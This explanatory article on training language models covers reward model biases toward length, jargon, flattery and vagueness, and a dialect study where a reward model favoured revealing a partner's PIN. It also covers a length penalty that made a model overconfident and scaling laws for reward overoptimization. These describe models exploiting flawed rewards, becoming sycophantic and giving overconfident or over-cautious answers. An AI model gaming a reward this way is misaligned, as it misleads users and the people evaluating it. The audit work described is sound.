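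The results for jargon show why both measures are useful. The reward models chose the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs, close to an even split, but people chose it in only 20.9%. Given those rates, the models and people had to disagree on at least 26.6% of pairs, and they actually disagreed on more than 50%. Unrelated choices made at these rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting which version people would prefer.

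### What the reward models and judges preferred

The researchers used 100 queries for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, they took real one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard that LMArena compiles from its users' votes. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about language processing research, where a vague answer is plainly worse. Three people judged each pair. For four of the features, these were paid online workers, but the vagueness pairs needed specialist knowledge, so the researchers judged those themselves. This weakens the vagueness result, one of their most striking, because the judges knew what the study was looking for.

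The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, an open collection of preference pairs. They chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs. They chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but not in the same pairs, and disagreed with people on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs.

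Structure produced the highest skew, 89.5%, but the lowest miscalibration, roughly 15%, because people also preferred the structured version most of the time. Tuning amplifies a preference whether or not people share it. A reward model can therefore pass this audit on lists and still produce a model that uses them even for an argument that needs connected prose.

Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose between the answers in each pair. They differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. All three models are now old, and a newer judge may have different biases, so a team has to measure the biases of the judge it uses.

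Some of the 39.4% reflects disagreement among the human raters. The paper's agreement rates imply that the three raters were unanimous on only about one in six length pairs and a little over half of the vagueness pairs. No reward model could match such labels perfectly. But this disagreement doesn't explain the gaps in skew, because random votes would have pulled the human figures towards 50%, and those for length and jargon were well below that.

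### From a lean in the data to a shortcut

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When exactly one answer in a pair was structured, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when exactly one answer used jargon.

On the counterfactual pairs, the average correlation between the five features and preferences was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The opposite signs show that people slightly disliked the features that the reward models favoured. This matters more than the difference in strength, which the paper describes by saying the features were nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices.

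Jargon illustrates how this could happen. In ordinary data, technical terms often accompany expertise, so raters who reward the expertise end up choosing the jargon too. When a rewrite adds the terms without the expertise, people dislike them, but the reward model still scores them favourably. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because all four reward models learned from the same dataset and the researchers did not train another on a balanced version of it. Some of the bias may therefore have come from the underlying language models.

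### Repairing the reward model with new pairs

To weaken the shortcuts, the researchers added counterfactual examples to the training data. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. The chosen answer and the labels stayed the same. Training on the new pair penalised the reward model if the added jargon made it score the rejected answer above the chosen one. Each repair used 500 to 1,000 such pairs, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary ones.

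Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer, hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
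| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. The reward models chose the long version less often than before, but it is uncertain whether they agreed with people any more about length. Training them to dislike sycophancy and structure may have pushed them away from human preferences, because they had not favoured these features more than people did.

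A single repair for length, jargon and vagueness together also worked. It brought the jargon skew down to about 23%, close to the human 20.9%, but left the length skew at 45.2%, well above the human 33.7%. The researchers did not tune a language model with the repaired reward models, so the effect on finished answers is unknown.

### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

A version of a model made to please voters can rank much higher on a public leaderboard than the version that is released. On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, but that score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. When LMArena tested the downloadable model, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

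In the more than 2,000 contests that LMArena published, the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, and heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models. Meta denied training on test sets and blamed the uneven quality that users reported on early problems with running the model. It has not explained how it trained the experimental version, so the link to preference tuning is inferred from LMArena's description and the style of the answers.

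*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to the release. Picking the highest of many measured scores favours variants that scored well by luck. If all 27 were equally good, the top score would still be expected to be about two standard errors above their true level. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* counters that this advantage disappears quickly as new votes arrive. Several of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

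The site has since tightened its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a company that lists a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. The company may still test several variants privately.

### Ranking models with style held constant

Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, treating each language model as a competitor with a fixed strength. In August 2024, the research group LMSYS, which then ran the site, added terms for style:

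P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ·z)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, z lists the differences in style between their answers, and γ gives the weight of each difference. A regression estimates the strengths and weights together from the votes. Ranking the models by s alone then estimates how they would compare if their answers had the same style.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) used four style features: length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. It calculated the difference in length as (length_A − length_B)/(length_A + length_B), then normalised the result. Before normalisation, answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, because a 20-token gap is much more noticeable between short answers.

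Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, one extra normalised unit of length raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. When style was held constant, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The experimental Maverick dropped from second to fifth under this control. That is a small drop compared with the gap to the released model in 32nd place, although scores in that part of the table were often close together. The two versions may have differed in substance, or in aspects of style that the four terms don't measure. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emojis to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and the experimental Maverick again did worse. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64%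 of the time. Emojis were the most conspicuous habit in Maverick's answers, but their weight was close to zero, so they probably weren't what won the votes.

The regression is correlational, so it cannot fully separate the effect of style from the effect of content. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. The regression may then attribute to style a preference that was due to content, and the controlled ranking would be unfair to a model that explains its work. The controlled score is therefore an estimate to read alongside the raw one.

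### Lower scores for a dialect

A reward model can also respond to the dialect a text is written in. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) also used matched texts to test 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They translated 1,843 examples from RewardBench, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked.

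All 17 reward models picked the chosen answer less often after translation into African American Language. The average drop was 4 percentage points, and it was statistically significant for 12 of the models. Some of the errors affected safety. One reward model preferred the refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred the answer that supplied a PIN when the same question left out the verb "is", as the dialect allows. All 17 also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language, so tuning with them would teach a model not to reply in the user's dialect.

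The evidence that reward models penalise African American Language itself is weaker. All 17 models scored the translated answers lower than the originals, but only one answer in each pair had been rewritten, so the rewriting itself may have lowered the scores. A second rewrite is meant to solve this problem. Speakers had also rated texts translated by these rules as only moderately natural. On 2,365 pairs that included text written by speakers, mostly tweets, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant preference. Those texts had no prompts and bore little resemblance to a chatbot's answers, so they don't settle the question either.

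*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), a later study, also found no uniform penalty for dialect. Reward models scored words found only in African American English higher than words found only in standard American English when the words stood alone. In full reasoning problems, the dialect lowered the score by an amount that depended on the task and the model. A team can't know whether its reward model has this bias without testing it.

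### The test: matched pairs and two win rates

The first half of the test is a counterfactual audit of the reward model, which a team can run before tuning. For each feature it worries about, the team rewrites answers twice and has several people judge each pair. It then compares the reward model's skew with the judges' and calculates the miscalibration. Each share has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 pairs and about 5 with 400. The team should also check whether the two versions differ in any other way, because if the jargon versions are all longer, for example, the audit partly measures length.

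Any AI judge used to evaluate the model needs the same audit, because a judge that favours long answers, as the reward model does, will score the fault as an improvement. Showing each pair in both orders reveals whether the judge favours the first or second position. With DPO, the team can audit the tuned model itself by checking which version has the higher log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Mire and colleagues scored the DPO models in their sample this way.

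The set should include prompts in the dialects of the people who will use the model, preferably written by people who speak those dialects. The team should check whether the reward model still picks the better answer for these prompts, especially on safety questions.

If the reward model favours a feature clearly more than people do, the team should repair the model before using it for tuning. Extra counterfactual pairs can help, but the team should add them only for features that fail the audit, given what happened to sycophancy and structure. A simple length penalty is another option, though it can make a model overconfident. After either repair, the team should rerun the audit on new pairs.

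The second half of the test runs after tuning, on the exact checkpoint and system prompt that the team will release. The team compares the new model's answers with the old model's and reports two win rates, one raw and one with length and format held constant. For AI judges, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) controls for length by fitting a regression to the judge's choices and predicting what they would be if both answers were equally long.

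If a tuned model won 58% of comparisons with answers one normalised unit longer, the length weight from Chatbot Arena would put its win rate at equal length at about 52%, so most of the apparent gain would come from length. A team should estimate the weights from its own comparisons, because they vary between uses. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site went back to uncontrolled scores for its search ranking in August 2025, after finding that style affected votes differently there.

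When the raw and length-adjusted win rates differ widely, the team should read a sample of the comparisons in which the new answer was much longer. If the extra text contains explanations or warnings that users need, the raw win rate is more accurate. If it repeats the question and adds a summary, the improvement is mostly padding, and the team should go back to the reward model before release.

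## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The simplest repair for a reward model that favours long answers is to subtract a little reward for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small model with such a penalty. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also got more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence in its answers. The researchers call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias in the reward leads training to exploit another.

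### Measuring overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N)·|accuracy_b − confidence_b|

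Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to 60 of its answers, and 42 of those (70%) are right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other 40, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means that it gives no information about which are right. In the example it is about 0.55. Relabelling every "90%" as "70%" would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.55, because the order of the answers wouldn't change. Rescaling can therefore correct uniform overconfidence, but it can't fix confidence that no longer tracks the model's mistakes.

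### Three penalties, twelve training runs

Lamparth and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt, here four, and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the score r, from which they subtracted the penalty:

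r′(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ·(number of tokens)/100

They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs of 600 steps at each setting that differed only in random seed. At λ = 8, cutting an answer from 204 tokens to 170 reduces the length penalty by 2.7 points of reward. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 2.7-point gap between two answers means that raters prefer the higher-scoring one 94% of the time.

They then asked each model 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it give a probability that its answer was correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the answers with the reference answers. The models also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. To measure sycophancy, the researchers challenged the models' answers and counted how often a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

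| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| ECE | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

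At λ = 8, the changes in TriviaQA accuracy, confidence, ECE and AUROC are all statistically significant. At λ = 4, only the reduction in length is clear. The model became more overconfident mostly because its accuracy fell by 15 points, while its confidence rose by 4. A team that checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty did no harm.

The runs with λ = 0 show that the penalty caused the damage, not training against the reward model itself. They used the same reward model, prompts and number of steps, but ended with nearly the same accuracy, confidence and calibration as the starting model. The starting model was already badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.26, so this control doesn't rule out harm from its earlier tuning.

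The experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts. Results also varied widely between seeds, and the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

At λ = 8, average confidence exceeds accuracy by 43 points, yet the ECE is 0.41. ECE can't be smaller than that gap if both come from the same answers, so perhaps some answers lacked a usable probability and counted only towards accuracy. The researchers did not measure whether the penalty led to more refusals, though they think it unlikely. If it did, some of the lost accuracy would come from missing answers rather than false ones.

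### How the pressure moves to another feature

Length and confidence are connected because an unsure model often hedges, which makes its answers longer. Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. Leng, Huang and colleagues, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), appended either a high or a low confidence score to otherwise identical answers. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version above the other, even when the dataset had marked the answer as rejected.

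Lamparth and colleagues use a simplified model to work out what happens when a developer removes length from such a reward. Suppose the reward is a·length + b·confidence + w·quality, with each feature measured in standard deviations from the reference model's average. If the features follow a normal distribution, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated, tuning shifts their averages by

confidence: (b + ρ·a)/β

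quality: (w + κ·a)/β

where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the reference model's answers, and κ is the correlation between length and quality. Removing the length term sets a to zero. Confidence then changes by −ρ·a/β and quality by −κ·a/β.

Take a = 1, b = 0.5, w = 1 and β = 1. Let longer answers be less confident (ρ = −0.6) and somewhat better (κ = 0.3). With the length term, tuning lowers confidence by 0.1 and raises quality by 1.3. Without it, tuning raises confidence by 0.5 and quality by only 1.0. The reward for confidence, b, is the same in both cases. But because longer answers were less confident, the reward for length had been lowering confidence, and the fix removed that effect. If ρ were positive, the same fix would have made the model less confident.

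This explanation fits the experiment, but the researchers did not test it directly. They infer that the penalty removed hedging that the reward model already scored lower, without checking how strongly the reward depended on confidence in the tuned model's answers. The explanation also accounts for the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. On the TriviaQA test, the model gives only a guess and a probability, so having less space is not an obvious reason for its guesses to get worse.

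A length penalty can also encourage behaviours other than overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who used the same kind of penalty on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found over-cautious refusals, but did not compare the rate with that of an unpenalised model. The penalty could also favour sycophancy. In 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, the training runs showed no clear change in sycophancy, perhaps because the starting model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when challenged.

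### Why a fixed test set can't detect the problem

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. They accept the fix if scores no longer rise with length and the model still picks the better answers. But tuning produces new answers, and the formulas above show that the features of these new answers depend on correlations in the reference model's answers. Those correlations may differ from the ones in the test set.

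Lamparth and colleagues prove that this gap can hide any of the important outcomes. They imagine four teams that apply the same fix to the same reward model and test the result on the same data, so all four get identical scores. Only their reference models differ. The table uses a = 1 and β = 1, and "other feature" means any unwanted trait that the fix did not target.

| Correlation of length with other feature | Correlation of length with quality | Change in other feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
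|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Real fix |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Relocated bias |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Adding more features, more answers, or even perfect labels of each answer's true quality to the test set would not help, because the labels would still describe the test answers and not the ones the tuned model writes.

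The proof shows that test-set scores can't guarantee a good outcome, but they may still help predict one. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well they worked under best-of-n and 0.61 with how well they worked under reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy still led to substantially different results.

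Measuring the tuned models' own answers does separate the four outcomes. A team tunes one model with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then compares the average of each feature and the average quality of the answers. This second proof is almost a matter of definition, because the rows of the table differ in how the features and quality change. The comparison requires a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of features chosen in advance, and it will miss a bias that moves to a feature outside the list.

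### Published fixes, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections, using best-of-n in place of a full training run because it takes less compute. Five reward models, with and without each correction, chose among 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model.

The first correction, by Huang and colleagues (2025), estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts that trend from the reward. Across all prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116. On school mathematics problems, one corrected reward model picked the right answer 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5% before the correction.

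The second correction, from *One Bias After Another* (2026), removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's activations. It weakened the correlation within prompts for all five reward models and improved the length-adjusted win rate for four. Lamparth and Fein also worked on this method, so the result would carry more weight if it came from an outside group. Both corrections lowered the win rate for a reward model that already slightly preferred shorter answers, which is another reason to audit a reward model before correcting it.

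They surveyed 30 published works on reward and preference biases and found none with enough evidence to establish a real fix. In five, including the two whose methods they had retested, output quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better outputs but did not measure enough other features to rule out that the bias had moved to one of those. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the effect on output quality. The standard is the paper's own, and most of the researchers behind these works could not have known it, so the result doesn't show that their fixes failed. But none of the works measured how confident the tuned model's answers were, and length corrections are the fixes most likely to change that.

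### Whether preference tuning itself harms calibration

In 2022, Anthropic researchers found that RLHF made a model's answer probabilities look miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions. Rescaling the probabilities with a single constant largely fixed the problem. Two years later, Leng and colleagues found that models tuned by reinforcement learning or DPO also stated higher confidence than their SFT versions. They retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics problems by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. The method treats chosen answers as correct, which is risky when both answers in a pair are wrong.

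*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why models are well calibrated before tuning. The researchers sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. By this measure, models trained only to predict text were well calibrated as long as they answered without writing out their reasoning first. If such a model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, lowering its confidence would improve its predictions of the training text, so training tends to remove the error. Rewarding preferred answers doesn't correct confidence in this way, and the instruction-tuned versions were not reliably calibrated.

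*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the untuned and finished versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.06 to 0.22. The finished assistants were also 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when a user supplied the same answer. Because the comparison covers all post-training, it doesn't show whether preference tuning caused the worse calibration.

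Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, come closer to isolating the cause. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways on identical data:

| Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but both reduced ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that SFT can repair calibration than that GRPO and DPO destroy it. The SFT data also included examples of the model judging its own answers on the same seven benchmarks, which may have made the repair look more general than it is.

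*The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which followed Mistral and Llama models through successive training stages, reports a harsher result. It found that DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards increased the volume of confident errors by up to 13.7 times. That is the largest increase, not a typical one, but it suggests that verifiable rewards don't avoid the problem. How developers score models may be part of the cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

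Together, these studies show that finished assistants are usually less well calibrated than the models they came from. They differ on how much of the loss is due to preference tuning, and another round of it left calibration unchanged in the λ = 0 runs, so a team has to measure the effect of its own training.

### The test: four measurements after every fix

After correcting a reward model, a team should optimise against the corrected reward before trusting the fix. Best-of-n is enough for a first check. Before release, the team should tune two models that differ only in whether the reward includes the correction. Comparing a tuned model with the model before tuning isn't a substitute, because it mixes the effect of the correction with the effect of tuning in general. The same test works for DPO because the test uses only the two tuned models' answers.

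On new prompts, the team should measure four things together:

- Length, to confirm that the fix did what it was meant to do.
- Confidence, as average stated confidence, ECE and AUROC.
- Sycophancy, for instance by challenging correct answers and counting how many the model abandons.
- Accuracy, on open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones, since only the open-ended questions revealed the loss in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

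Counting refusals as well would settle the question that their accuracy figures leave open. Tests of calibration should also measure accuracy, because training for calibration alone can reward wrong answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that a model may learn to answer incorrectly so that it can easily match its confidence to its accuracy, since a model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has a perfect ECE.

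The runs at λ = 8 varied so much that the team needs several seeds to judge the method. It must also test the exact checkpoint it plans to release, which may be better or worse than the average. The grader should be independent of the reward model. If the team plans to use the corrected reward model with other starting models, it should repeat the comparison on at least two of them.

A clear drop in accuracy or rise in calibration error should stop the release, even if length has improved. The team can then try weaker versions of the correction. If one gives better answers than the uncorrected reward, the original correction was too strong. If none does, length was probably a useful signal of quality, and the team needs a different fix.

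The team should also compare the spread of reward scores before and after the correction. Because the tuned model depends on r/β, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. If the correction narrows the spread, some of the apparent improvement could come from weaker tuning instead of from removing the bias.

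## What happens when a reward is optimised too far

Even a reward model that passes an audit is only an estimate of what people prefer, so a team can still optimise too far against it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured where quality stops rising and starts to fall, and later studies still copy its set-up.

### A large reward model in place of people

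To find the turning point, researchers need to know the true quality of answers at many stages of optimisation, and human judgements on that scale are expensive. Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

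The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell.

One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top choice was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. That rating shows that the gold model is an imperfect substitute for a person. It also shows how noisy single questions are, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

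### The shape of the rise and fall

Let R be the average gold reward, measured from the starting policy, and let d be the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α and β are constants fitted to each set of results, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. A larger α means quality rises faster at the start, and a larger β means it starts to fall sooner.

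For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward curve is α − 2βd, so the reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the whole gain has disappeared. For reinforcement learning, setting the slope to zero gives a peak at ln d = α/β − 1.

The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from n alone. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, and let u be the share that an answer beats. Picking the best of n multiplies the probability of that answer by n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

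KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The true value is lower if the model often repeats the same answer.

The table applies the formulas to a hypothetical proxy with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| n | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
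| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Best-of-16 already achieves 90% of the possible gain. The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping somewhat early costs little.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and its predictions held. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold reward. KL is therefore useful for comparing checkpoints from one training method, but not for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning.

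### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better in true quality, and the other point is noise. Quality therefore still rises with the proxy score, at half the rate.

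The true reward falls only if the proxy's errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy that rewards length may keep doing so far beyond the point where extra length helps. Gao and colleagues expect such errors to account for most of β, though they did not test this separately.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxies produced higher gold scores and a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

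The size of the policy mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty made the policy stop changing sooner but did not improve its gold score at any given KL divergence, so it worked like early stopping. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which made the proxy overstate quality by more. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds, setting the penalty's weight amounts to choosing when to stop, and a team setting up a training run still has to find out where the gold score peaks.

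### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. Instead of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human-written one in the dataset.

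Most runs under a loose constraint peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately. The largest model held up better, especially with IPO, whose loss sets a fixed target for the margin between the two answers instead of always rewarding a wider one. Adding a length correction changed the curve but did not prevent the decline.

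The formula for reinforcement learning and the one for best-of-n, which is quadratic in d, both fitted these win rates well. The experiment therefore supports the claim that win rates rise and then fall as d increases, but it can't show which formula is right.

The cause must be somewhat different for DPO, because its loss doesn't directly constrain answers outside the preference pairs. Many policies can therefore fit the pairs equally well, including some that often write poor answers of a kind not covered by the data.

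For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly correlated much with the win rate. A team that picks the DPO checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore be picking one from well after the win rate peaked.

### How far a given amount of data allows

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

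The reasoning treats answers as random draws from a normal distribution of quality. The best of N draws lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't point to anything better than the best of those 2M. Only a share p of the answers will be relevant to any one prompt. Separately, a policy that stays within K of its starting point can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. Whichever limit is lower applies:

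gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality. The KL budget should therefore be close to ln(pM). With a smaller budget, the team wastes information in its data, and with a larger one it risks overoptimisation. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule can't supply the budget itself, but it does show how the budget should grow. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means roughly ten times as many samples.

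Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The difference between √(ln M) and ln M was not statistically significant for that proxy. The evidence that returns diminish very quickly is much stronger than the evidence for the square root.

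The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the curve partly measures the benefit of more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers. They did not train a policy or use human labels, so a team should treat the rule as a planning guide and still measure its own peak.

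### Several reward models instead of one

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should make each mistake harder to exploit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with ensembles of five reward models. In some ensembles, the models shared one pretraining run (the first stage of training, on general text) and differed only in the random seed used when learning from preferences. In others, each model had its own pretraining run.

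On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the SFT model 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of reward models that shared the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models raised it to 90%. Separate pretraining is expensive, and many teams start all their reward models from the same public model.

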